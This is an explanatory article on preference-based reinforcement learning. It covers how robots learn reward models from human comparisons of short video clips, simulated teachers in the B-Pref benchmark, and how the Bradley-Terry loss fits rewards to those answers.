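# Learning robot rewards from human comparisons of video clips: disagreement sampling and PrefPPO

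## The problem and the training loop

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot, or any other program that acts step by step, from a person's choices between examples of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores the robot at every step, which somebody has to write before training can start. In the preference-based version, a person compares several hundred pairs of short video clips of the robot and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network learns from these choices to score the robot's behaviour, and the robot trains on those scores.

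Learning a reward from human comparisons is useful when the reward is hard to write by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. It is hard to see what formula would produce this behaviour. Tumbling along the floor would score just as well on a reward for rotation, plain jumping would score well on a reward for height, and the sum of the two leaves out the landing. But people can recognise a backflip and, more usefully in the early stages, can tell which of two failed attempts came closer. The researchers made 900 of these comparisons themselves in under an hour, or less than four seconds each.

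Demonstrating the task to the robot is an obvious alternative that works in many cases. But *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) points out that people can hardly control a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body. Grading each of its movements is not much easier. Comparing two outcomes is less demanding than either demonstrating the task or grading movements.

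### Policies, rewards and segments

A simulation advances in small time steps. At each step the robot is in some state $s$, usually a list of joint positions and speeds, and takes an action $a$, usually a set of motor torques. The policy is the rule that picks the action; here it is a neural network that takes in the state and gives out probabilities over actions. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the number that goes with a single step. Run the policy for a while, write down every state and action in order, and the result is a trajectory. Its return is the sum of its rewards, normally with the later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1:

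$$R = r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

Christiano and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.995 for their robots, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 61 per cent of an immediate one. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the average return.

A segment, or clip, is a short stretch of one trajectory:

$$\sigma = ((s_0,a_0), (s_1,a_1), \dots, (s_{k-1},a_{k-1}))$$

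In the 2017 robot experiments, a segment lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task. The teacher, whoever compares the segments, sees each one as a video, while the learning program receives it as numbers. A query is one request to compare two segments, and a method's budget is the total number of queries it may use in one training run.

### Act, ask, refit

The method keeps two neural networks going at once. One is the policy. The other is the reward model, written $\hat r$, which takes in a state and an action and gives out a number to stand in for the reward nobody wrote. Three steps update them in turn:

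1. **Act.** The policy controls the robot in simulation and produces trajectories. The reward model puts a number on every step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so as to raise the total.
2. **Ask.** The program cuts pairs of segments out of these trajectories and sends them to the teacher, who picks the better one, calls a tie, or declines to compare them. It may draw the pairs at random or favour those on which several reward models disagree.
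3. **Refit.** The reward model trains on all the answers so far, so that in each pair the segment the teacher preferred tends to get the higher total.

The policy then resumes acting under a slightly different reward. In the 2017 version, the three steps ran in parallel, with trajectories, answers and network weights passing between them as they became available. Later implementations mostly alternate between steps. The policy trains for a fixed number of steps, stops for a batch of queries, and resumes once the reward model has been trained on the new answers.

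The training loop keeps asking for comparisons of the policy's current behaviour because a reward model fitted only to early answers becomes unreliable as the policy improves. Christiano and colleagues tested the simpler approach of collecting all the answers first and fitting the reward model once, and it worked badly. An untrained robot flails, so early comparisons teach the reward model to tell better flailing from worse. As the policy improves, the robot reaches situations that no answer covered, and the policy is then trained to maximise unreliable predictions. In the video game Pong, which the same experiments used alongside the robot tasks, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never learned to score, so rallies went on without end. The loop still needs some early answers to get started, and in the robot tasks a quarter of the comparisons came from a policy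 with random weights.

### Learning from fresh or stored experience

The first step leaves open which reinforcement learning algorithm to use, and the choice matters more here than usual because the reward keeps changing. On-policy algorithms learn only from experience that the current policy has just produced. The standard example is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which gathers a batch of steps, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, makes those actions more likely (with a limit on how far one update can move the policy), and discards the batch. Off-policy algorithms keep learning from old experience. Soft actor-critic (SAC), for example, stores every step in a replay buffer and draws random samples from it long after the policy that produced them has changed, so it can use each simulated step many times. But each stored step carries the reward that the reward model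 gave it at the time, which is out of date once the reward model is refitted. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, describes SAC as learning more from its experience than PPO but, because it reuses old experience, coping worse with a changing reward. Its pseudocode for the whole procedure treats the two families differently in only one line, which empties the buffer after each round if the algorithm is on-policy.

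"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) uses on-policy algorithms because the reward changes during training. PEBBLE (2021) uses SAC, an off-policy algorithm, and recomputes every stored reward each time the reward model is refit.

### Two costs

Training uses both human answers to queries and simulation steps, and published results count them separately. Feedback efficiency is how good a policy becomes for a given number of queries, and sample efficiency is how good it becomes for a given number of simulation steps. The two counts are nearly independent, because the experimenter sets the query budget, while the number of steps depends mostly on the reinforcement learning algorithm and how long it is allowed to run. The Atari video-game runs of Christiano and colleagues took 50 million time steps and 5,500 human answers, or about one answer for every 9,000 steps.

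An older experiment shows that reducing the number of expert judgments can require much more simulation. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had a simulated robot learn to find its way through a maze while an expert ranked the runs it demonstrated. Their learner reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, while a baseline that relied on the expert's judgments alone, with no learned estimate of them, needed 140. The learner needed fewer because, between demonstrations, the robot tried out 70 candidate policies, seven at a time over ten rounds, and used the learned estimate to choose which one to show the expert. Each trial lasted 2,000 time steps. With those settings, the whole search took about 2,500 trial runs, compared with roughly 140 for the baseline.

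Modern methods also trade simulation steps against human answers, though less obviously. Letting the robot explore before the first query takes simulation steps but no answers, and is meant to make the clips varied enough to be worth comparing. Switching from PPO to SAC reduces the number of steps but does not by itself reduce the number of questions the teacher must answer.

Whether it matters more to save on human answers or on computing depends on their prices. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25 and the five hours of labour behind 5,000 answers cost about $36. They concluded that further reducing the number of answers was already bringing diminishing returns. Their estimate assumes the US minimum wage and 2017 cloud prices. When only a specialist can judge the clips, the answers again make up most of the cost.

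### From ranked demonstrations to short clips

The maze experiment is an early example of the method. The 2011 work came out of swarm robotics, where the expert cannot write a reward for one small robot or demonstrate what it should do, and can only say whether its latest behaviour is better than the earlier ones. Akrour and colleagues described each run by the share of time the robot spent in various sensorimotor states, which a clustering program identified from the raw sensor and motor readings. They fitted a linear formula over those shares to the expert's rankings and used it to predict how much the expert would like a new run. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a more principled rule for choosing which policy to show the expert next. On two small problems, getting an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, it needed about 15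 rankings to match a competing method that starts from an expert's demonstration.

The expert in these experiments had to consider a whole run at a time. The same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* had an expert compare two short runs from the same starting state. In three of the four tasks, the runs lasted only ten or twenty time steps. The learner favored queries where plausible policies behaved differently. The method used the answers to update a probability distribution over policies directly, without fitting a reward model. Each policy was a simple function of hand-picked features, such as a car's position and speed and some products of the two. The approach also needed a simulator that could start from any state.

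All three early papers used a program that knew the task, rather than a human teacher, to answer the queries, so their small query counts are hard to generalize to people.

Christiano and colleagues kept the short comparisons of Wilson's group and the overall scheme of Akrour's group, but changed nearly all the details. They replaced the linear formulas with neural networks, so nobody had to choose features. The 2017 paper describes Akrour's features as hand-coded, which is not quite accurate because it overlooks the clustering. The two clips could start from different states, since an experimenter cannot simply put a complicated robot into any posture. The teachers were people, mostly contractors given a sentence or two of instruction per task, and they took three to five seconds to answer an average query. Because the clips were short, the team estimated that it had collected about a hundred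 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in less than ten times the human time. Raw query counts therefore mean little across studies unless the clips are of similar length.

With 700 queries, the 2017 method performed nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. The evidence from human feedback is limited because it comes from one training run per task, and an author answered the queries on two of the eight tasks.

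In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation, an on-policy algorithm older than PPO, for their robots. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method around PPO for their 2021 benchmark and named it PrefPPO. They also added a phase of free exploration before the first query. PrefPPO scores therefore apply to the 2021 version and may differ from what the 2017 code would have achieved.

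### The task suites

A backflip has no true reward, so the only way to judge one is to watch it. To get numbers, experimenters take tasks that already have a reward function, hide it from the learner, and use it afterwards to score the policy. Four collections of such tasks supply most of the results:

- **MuJoCo Gym** is a set of robot tasks in OpenAI's Gym library that run on the MuJoCo physics simulator. They range from balancing a pole to making a four-legged "Ant" walk.
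- **DeepMind Control Suite** also runs on MuJoCo. Comparisons of preference methods lean on its locomotion tasks, such as Walker-walk (two legs) and Quadruped-walk (four).
- **Meta-world** has a robot arm carry out tabletop jobs such as pressing a button or sweeping an object into a hole. The usual score is the share of attempts that succeed.
- **IsaacGym**, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, runs the physics on a graphics processor, with thousands of copies of a robot moving at once. Simulation steps become very cheap there, which takes much of the sting out of PPO's habit of throwing experience away.

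In the standard Gym tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, so a learner can discover that falling matters even when the reward is hidden. Christiano and colleagues removed these early endings and added a penalty to the hidden reward instead. They also removed the penalty on large motor torques, because people can't see torque in a video.

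## Collecting comparisons from people or a simulated teacher

### Clip length

What a person can judge from a clip depends first on its length. In the study by Christiano and colleagues, raters needed a while just to understand very short clips, so shortening them further would have saved little time. For longer clips, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to length. The team aimed for the shortest length at which this was true and chose 1.5 seconds for the robots.

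Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more from an answer about longer clips than from one about shorter clips, but less per frame of video. This is probably because the rater judges each clip as a whole, and the reward model has to infer which steps led to that judgment.

Two experiments shortened the segments to a single time step. In the 2017 robot tasks, with 700 simulated answers per run, single-step segments did much worse, and the team judged that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to match the results of longer ones. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, ran a similar test on the Quadruped task and also found that longer segments worked better, which they attributed to the extra context. In both tests, a program answered the queries using the true reward, so human perception can't explain the advantage of longer segments there. A person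 would probably find single frames even harder to compare, because a still picture doesn't show the robot's speed.

When people made the comparisons, later studies kept clips close to the 2017 length. PEBBLE's human trainers saw one-second clips. *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) used 1.25-second clips to teach a drone to fly vertical loops. Lengths vary more with simulated teachers. On the Meta-world arm tasks, segments were 10 time steps long in the PEBBLE experiments and 25 in B-Pref.

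Some tasks are hard to judge from clips of a second or two. In the video game Qbert, the 2017 method never learned to beat the first level from human comparisons, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

### Four possible answers

The 2017 raters used the arrow keys to answer, pressing left or right to choose a clip, up for a tie, and down for "can't tell". The program stored each usable answer as a pair of numbers that add up to 1, along with the two segments being compared.

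| Answer | Stored label | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Left is better | (1, 0) | Raises the left clip's total relative to the right's |
| Right is better | (0, 1) | The reverse |
| Tie | (0.5, 0.5) | Pulls the two totals together |
| Can't tell | None | None, because the program drops the pair |

Researchers disagree about whether to keep ties. Christiano and colleagues considered them quite informative as long as they don't become too common. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, filter them out, arguing that they don't help the model tell good clips from bad. The first view seems better supported, since a tie trains the model to value two different movements equally, and on B-Pref's Quadruped task a teacher that declared ties was more useful than one that always picked a clip.

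A "can't tell" answer takes the rater's time but adds nothing to the data. Raters for the video games were told to use it only when they were really confused. Raters for the pendulum task were told to expect many ties, when the pendulum had fallen in both clips, and many "can't tells", when it had swung off the screen. In the drone study, the annotator looked at 1,064 pairs to produce 1,000 labels, so about 6 per cent of the comparisons produced no label. It makes little difference there whether a budget of 1,000 counts pairs shown or labels obtained, but it would matter more on a task where the action is hard to see.

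### What the raters were told

The contractors in the 2017 experiments had never seen the robots before. Their general instruction was to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they saw in it. Each task also had its own short guide. The Hopper guide defined the robot's centre as the joint nearest its pointed end. Contractors were to prefer movement of the centre to the right, and to treat moving left as worse than standing still. If the two clips were about equal on that, they were to choose the one with the higher centre. For Ant, they were to look first for standing upright, or failing that, for the highest centre, and to use speed to the right only to break ties.

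These guides are close to reward functions written in words. Whoever wrote them knew what the benchmark rewards, and raters applied a ranked list of criteria to several hundred pairs of clips. The benchmark results therefore show that people can convey a goal somebody has already spelled out. They are weaker evidence that the method works for goals nobody can spell out, which are the goals it is meant for.

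One of the guides also covers how to weigh the different moments within a clip. In Reacher, where an arm should keep its tip close to a target, contractors were told that being near for part of the clip and far for the rest was worse than staying at a medium distance throughout. Without this instruction, some people would probably have preferred the clip in which the arm touched the target.

For the video games, raters had to play for five minutes before judging any clips. They were also supposed to ignore how the player got into its situation, for instance how many lives it had left.

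### When to ask

A program with 700 queries to spend can ask most of them early, spread them evenly, or save them for later. Christiano and colleagues leaned towards the start. After the opening quarter from the untrained policy, they let the rate of queries fall with the number of time steps $T$ in proportion to

$$\frac{2\times 10^6}{T + 2\times 10^6}$$

The rate of comparisons falls to half its initial value after two million steps and to a quarter after six million. Contractors followed this schedule only approximately because they chose when to work. One contractor strayed from the schedule on Hopper, and the researchers blame this for that run's irregular progress.

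Lee and colleagues tested batch schedules for B-Pref, using PEBBLE and an error-free simulated teacher. They kept the total number of comparisons the same, but the falling schedule began with batches twice as large as the even schedule's, and the rising schedule with batches half as large. On most tasks, neither did much better than even batches.

Evenly sized batches can also finish early. In the PEBBLE experiments with 1,400 questions on Walker, the program asked 140 questions every 20,000 steps, so the teacher finished after ten sessions, or roughly the first 200,000 steps. Apparently the exact schedule matters little as long as the program asks some questions while the policy is improving. But asking every question before training starts produced the endless Pong rallies described earlier.

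### Human answers against simulated ones

For the eight robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues compared a person answering 700 queries with a program that answered 350, 700 or 1,400 and always picked the segment with the higher true reward. At three to five seconds an answer, 700 queries take a person 35 to 58 minutes.

Human answers were usually slightly less useful than simulated ones. Depending on the task, 700 human answers were as useful as somewhere between 350 and 700 simulated answers. These figures are rough because each task had only one human run, while the simulated curves average five runs each, and training on a learned reward was less stable than ordinary reinforcement learning. One lucky or unlucky run could shift a task from one end of that range to the other.

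On Ant, however, the policy trained on the contractors' comparisons scored much higher on the hidden reward than the one trained on the simulated teacher's. The researchers attribute this to the instruction to put standing upright first. The benchmark's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was cruder and helped learning less. On that account, the contractors did better because they followed a rule that was easier to learn from, not because they judged the hidden reward more accurately than a program that could read it.

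Training on 1,400 simulated answers gave slightly better results than training directly on the true reward, perhaps for a similar reason. The team guesses that a learned reward assigns reward to whatever usually comes before success, so the robot gets rewarded earlier. In the racing game Enduro, a player making random moves hardly ever overtakes another car, but people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. The policy trained on their answers beat the one trained on the real score with the same kind of algorithm.

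On most of the video games, training with human answers worked about as well as training with simulated ones or slightly worse, and often matched the results from 40 per cent fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons but didn't test which of them mattered: people made mistakes, contractors on the same run disagreed with each other, and they worked in bursts, which bunched their answers around a few stages of training.

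### Teaching new behaviours

Besides Hopper's backflip, which took 900 queries, the 2017 team taught Half-Cheetah, a two-legged simulated robot, to move forward on one leg, using 800 queries in under an hour. They also used about 1,300 queries and four million frames to teach the Enduro driver to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though it still had trouble when the background changed. The researchers answered all these queries themselves.

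Four years later, Lee and colleagues used PEBBLE to teach a Hopper to do a backflip with only 50 queries. They also taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 queries and Quadruped to wave a front leg with 200, again answering the queries themselves.

The fall from 900 queries to 50 does not establish an eighteenfold improvement, because the two backflips were not a controlled comparison. The 2017 Hopper came from OpenAI's Gym, while the PEBBLE experiments used the DeepMind Control Suite. The earlier robot had to flip repeatedly and land upright each time, whereas the later paper only describes a backflip. The clips differed in length, the teachers were different people, and each team judged by eye when the result was good enough. Neither paper reports a search for the smallest sufficient number of queries. The 2017 team kept the settings of its benchmark runs, so 900 may have been far more than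 it needed. PEBBLE also differs from the older method in its learning algorithm, its exploration before the first query and its way of choosing pairs, and nobody taught a backflip with the old method under the new conditions. PEBBLE probably does need fewer answers, but the evidence comes from the benchmark tasks, where both methods had the same teacher.

In another PEBBLE demonstration, the two-legged Walker trained on the benchmark's reward function reached the maximum score while using only one leg. When trained on 200 human answers instead, it learned to walk on both. A simulated teacher that answers from the benchmark's reward would not have corrected the one-legged gait, because that gait already earned the maximum score.

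Merk and colleagues tested the method on a real aircraft. One annotator gave 1,000 answers about a simulated drone, and the trained policy then flew loops on a 220-gram quadrotor. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The same settings and another 1,000 answers produced a vertical figure of eight, for which the team had written no reward. The annotator also chose which saved version of the policy to fly, a fairly valuable human judgment that isn't included in the count of 1,000.

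In the drone study, Merk and colleagues also found that the judgments depended on the camera's viewpoint. A loop that looks round from one side may look lopsided from another. To place the camera well, someone already needs an idea of what the finished manoeuvre should look like.

### The simulated teacher

People are too slow for testing algorithms. Testing one method on one task with six kinds of teacher, ten runs each and 1,000 queries a run, takes 60,000 answers. At four seconds each, a person would need about 67 hours to give them, while a program answers each query immediately.

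The simulated teachers of 2017 and of the PEBBLE paper made no errors. For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues built one that can make several kinds. Given two segments, each $H$ steps long, it works through four steps:

1. **Skip.** It adds up the true reward of each segment. If even the better total is below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it discards the query, as a person might when neither clip shows anything worth judging.
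2. **Tie.** If the two totals differ by less than a second threshold $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it returns the label (0.5, 0.5).
3. **Choose.** Otherwise it draws a winner at random, with probabilities that favour the segment with more reward.
4. **Slip.** With probability $\epsilon$ it reports the opposite of what it chose.

The probability in the third step is

$$P[\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^j_t,a^j_t)\right)}$$

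where $\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j$ means that the teacher prefers segment $i$ to segment $j$. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better segment. At $\beta = 0$ it tosses a coin, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it always picks the higher total. At $\beta = 1$, a lead of one point wins 73 per cent of the time and a lead of three points 95 per cent.

The $\gamma$ in this formula is separate from the discount factor used to train the policy. It shrinks earlier rewards rather than later ones, to imitate a rater who mostly remembers how the clip ended. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a segment of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about two thirds of the total weight, and the first step has less than 1 per cent of the last step's weight.

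B-Pref uses six settings. The first has no faults, and each of the others changes one thing about it.

| Setting | What changes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Nothing ($\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$, both thresholds 0) | Always picks the segment with more true reward |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | Errs more often when the totals are close |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Gives the wrong answer one time in ten |
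| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ | Discards pairs in which both segments are poor |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ | Calls near-equal pairs a tie |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Judges mostly by the end of the segment |

(The appendix to the B-Pref paper prints $\epsilon = 0$ for Mistake. That would make it identical to Oracle, so the 0.1 in the main text must be the intended value.)

A fixed threshold would mean different things on different tasks, because their rewards come in different sizes. Lee and colleagues therefore tie both thresholds to how well the robot is currently doing:

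$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}}$$

$T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current policy's average return. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the policy earns 500 points, an average 50-step segment is worth 25 points and the threshold is 2.5. The Skip teacher then discards a pair when both segments earn less than 2.5, and the Equal teacher calls a tie when they are less than 2.5 apart. The threshold rises as the robot improves, so the Skip teacher requires higher returns and the Equal teacher requires larger differences. The constant $\beta$ isn't adjusted in this way, so the Stoc teacher chooses more randomly on tasks with small rewards.

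Lee and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single setting that matches a real person. They kept the faults separate to measure the effect of each, and anyone can combine them.

### What the simulated teacher leaves out

All six settings begin with the sum of the true reward over a segment. Real raters often judge clips by something else. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the true return displayed above each one, to help with pairs that were hard to separate. In comparisons like the one the paper illustrates, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return, because the other robot looked clumsy or took an indirect route. Eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) rated clips one at a time instead of comparing them, and often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same return.

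The drone study gives a figure for this gap, but it is unclear what the figure measures. Merk and colleagues report 60.7 per cent agreement, excluding ties, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Their abstract and discussion describe this as agreement between the annotator and the hand-written reward, but their results section describes it as agreement between the annotator and the reward model learned from the annotator's own answers. If the abstract and discussion are right, the hand-written reward was a poor guide to what the annotator wanted. If the results section is right, the figure is more a measure of how badly the model fitted the answers.

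People may also look beyond what happens in the clip. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving game in which each move costs a point, a coin earns one and reaching the goal earns 50. Within a short clip, a driver who collects coins while heading away from the goal can earn more than one who drives straight towards it, so a simulated teacher prefers the first driver, though many people would prefer the second. Two other models of human choice allow for this. In the regret model, people judge how far each action falls short of the best one available. In the other, people judge the reward earned plus any change in the driver's prospects between the start and end of the clip. The two models are equivalent when the game involves no chance, and earlier work by Knox's group found that they fitted human answers better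 than summed reward did.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tried to get people to answer the way the algorithm assumes. Showing them the relevant totals brought their answers close to the chosen model, but this is impossible when the reward is unknown. Teaching people the model also worked, but in a follow-up experiment the effect did not carry over to a new task, possibly because the session was too tiring. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for some models in some settings. The 2017 instruction to consider only what happens in the clip looks like an early attempt to do this, since it steers raters towards summed reward.

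A rater's beliefs about the robot's abilities can also affect their answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) analyses a choice between a risky move and a safe one. A rater who overestimates the robot will tend to prefer the risky move, expecting the robot to handle what follows, and a policy trained on that answer may end up in situations it can't handle. None of the simulated teachers in B-Pref include expectations about what happens after the clip ends.

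The Mistake teacher gets one answer in ten wrong, however obvious the pair is. Li and colleagues argue that human errors depend on what the clips show, and that people make mistakes when two clips look alike, when the important detail is tiny (their example is a barely visible football), or when large motor torques make the movement look unstable. The Stoc teacher is a little closer to this, because it errs mostly when the two clips have similar returns, but clips with similar returns can look nothing alike. Li and colleagues wrote simulated teachers that make errors of the kinds they describe, and in some settings these errors harmed a method designed to filter out wrong labels more than uniform errors did. The error patterns are plausible, but they come from the researchers' reasoning, not from measurements of real raters.

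B-Pref also assumes a single teacher with a single reward. When several people compare clips, one may care about speed and another about smoothness, and neither is wrong. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates this by scoring each trajectory on three aspects of behaviour and weighting them differently for each simulated user. It also adds B-Pref-style noise that changes 16 or 28 per cent of the labels. A method that treats all the answers as one person's would mistake differences in preference for additional noise. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), whose main tests use an error-free simulated teacher, suggests that crowd-sourced labels caused difficulties for this reason.

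Despite these differences, policies trained on human answers have sometimes performed nearly as well as those trained on simulated answers. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared human and simulated teachers on three walking and hopping datasets and four robot-arm tasks. The average score was 75.5 with human teachers and 78.6 with simulated ones. Scores on the arm tasks hardly differed, and the hopping dataset scored slightly higher with human teachers, but one of the two walking datasets dropped from 108.1 with simulated teachers to 90.8 with human ones. The rating study with eight participants also found only a small gap between policies trained on human and simulated ratings. In both studies, though, the learner worked from a fixed collection of clips. In the full training loop, a wrong answer can also change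 what the robot does next, and therefore which clips the rater sees later.

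## Fitting the reward model to the answers

The teacher's answer ranks two clips, but the reinforcement learning algorithm needs a numerical reward for every time step. Nearly all the methods covered here learn these rewards from the rankings using the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns paired comparisons into scores.

### From step rewards to a predicted answer

The reward model gives a number to every step of both clips, and the program adds up the numbers for each clip. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a clip's chance of winning is proportional to the exponential of its total:

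$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

Dividing top and bottom by the first exponential leaves only $\Delta$, the first total minus the second:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

The Stoc teacher uses the same formula, with the true reward in place of the learned one. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

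Training changes the network's weights so that the answers the teacher actually gave become more probable. It does this by reducing the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum_{\text{answers}} \Big( \mu_1 \log \hat P + (1-\mu_1) \log (1-\hat P) \Big)$$

where $\hat P$ is the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first clip, and $\mu_1$ is the first number in the stored label, which is 1 if the teacher preferred the first clip, 0 if the teacher preferred the second, and 0.5 for a tie.

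Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 1.2 for the first clip and 0.4 for the second. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is 0.69. If the person does prefer it, the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If the person prefers the second clip, the loss is $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$. If the person judges the clips equal, the loss is the average of these two values, 0.77.

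The slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\hat P - \mu_1$, and its size determines how strongly each answer changes the gap. Here the slope is −0.31 if the person agrees, 0.19 for a tie and 0.69 if the person disagrees. Training therefore widens the gap a little after agreement and narrows it a little after a tie and a lot after disagreement.

Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by assuming that 10 per cent of answers are random. Half of those would favour the first clip, so the predicted probability that the person prefers it becomes $0.9 \times 0.69 + 0.05 = 0.671$. The loss is then 0.40 if the person prefers the first clip and 1.11 if they prefer the second.

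Because a clip's total reward is the sum of its steps' rewards, each answer gives an equally strong training signal to the reward of every step in a clip. Over many clips, steps that appear mostly in preferred clips end up with higher rewards.

### What comparisons leave open

Adding the same constant to every step's reward raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount. The difference between the totals doesn't change, so the loss doesn't either. This means that no number of comparisons between equally long clips can determine the constant.

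Adding a constant to the reward matters when episodes can end early. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 points for every step it stays upright, in an episode that lasts 1,000 steps unless it falls. Staying up earns 500 points and falling at step 10 earns 5. If we subtract 1 from the reward at every step, staying up scores −500 and falling at step 10 scores −5, so the best policy is to fall as soon as possible. Yet both reward functions predict the same answer to every comparison of 50-step clips.

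A comparison could determine the constant if one clip included the end of an episode and the missing steps counted as zero, because the constant would then add more to the longer clip. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings to avoid giving away information about the task, which also makes the constant harmless. When all episodes are equally long, it adds the same amount to every return and can't change which policy is best. In the video games, they got the same effect by hiding lost lives and game endings from the learner.

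Christiano and colleagues also shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero, since the comparisons don't determine their level, and rescaled them to a fixed spread. The comparisons do carry some information about scale, because it reflects how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. Doubling all the rewards in the example above raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.83. But doubling doesn't change which policy earns the most. It mainly makes settings such as the learning rate unsuitable, and with a fixed spread the team could keep the settings it used for ordinary rewards.

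*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that even unlimited comparisons based on summed reward may fail to identify a reward function with the right best policies. This can happen when episodes differ in length, when clips last a single step, or when the teacher makes no errors. To illustrate the last case, suppose a safe move earns 2 and a risky move earns either nothing or a large prize, with equal chances. The risky move is better on average if the prize is 5, but the safe move is better if the prize is 3. An error-free teacher comparing single outcomes ranks them in the same order in both cases, so the rankings can't show which move is better. A teacher who makes more errors on close pairs reveals how far apart the outcomes are. Longer clips also help, because they let the teacher weigh one large prize against several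 small ones. Still, the error-free simulated teachers in many benchmark experiments reveal less about the reward than a slightly unreliable teacher would.

Some changes to a reward alter the comparisons it predicts without changing which policies are best. One such change assigns every state a "potential", a number for how promising it is, and adds the rise in potential to each step's reward (with the new potential discounted by $\gamma$). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites a 1999 proof that this never changes which policies are best. But it does raise the total reward of a clip that ends in a more promising state than it began in, so two reward models can predict different answers and be equally good to train on. It is also possible for two reward models to predict identical answers even though training on one of them makes the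 robot fall over.

### Three networks instead of one

A few hundred answers don't determine a neural network with thousands of weights. Several networks may fit them equally well and disagree about behaviour that no clip has shown. The 2017 method and B-Pref both train an ensemble of three and use the average as the reward. (The spread between the three also helps to choose queries.)

In the 2017 robot tasks, each network had two hidden layers of 64 units and trained on its own resampled set of answers. From 700 answers, the program drew 700 times with replacement, so it drew some answers more than once and missed about 37 per cent ($1/e$). The team held out the same fraction to validate each network, presumably the answers not drawn for that network.

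The program penalised large weights, a technique known as L2 regularisation, and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on training answers. A higher ratio means the network is memorising its training answers, and a lower one suggests the penalty is too strong for it to learn much from them. In some tasks the team also used dropout, which switches off random units during training.

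The program normalised each network's output separately before averaging. Otherwise, a network whose outputs were ten times as large as the others' would have largely determined the average.

Lee and colleagues built larger networks for B-Pref, with three layers of 256 units, and fitted them more simply. They mention L2 regularisation only as an idea for future work, and instead use a tanh function at the output to keep each step's reward between −1 and 1. A limit like this is useful with an error-free teacher, because a network that ranks every pair correctly can always reduce the loss further by scaling up all its rewards. Without a limit, the rewards would keep growing throughout training. The limit is loose, though, since the total for a 50-step clip can still range from −50 to 50.

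The 2017 tests make it hard to tell how much the ensemble helps. Christiano and colleagues ran their method with a single network, but they chose its queries at random because measuring disagreement requires more than one network. The fair comparison is with a full ensemble that also received random queries. They plotted both but drew no conclusion about the ensemble itself.

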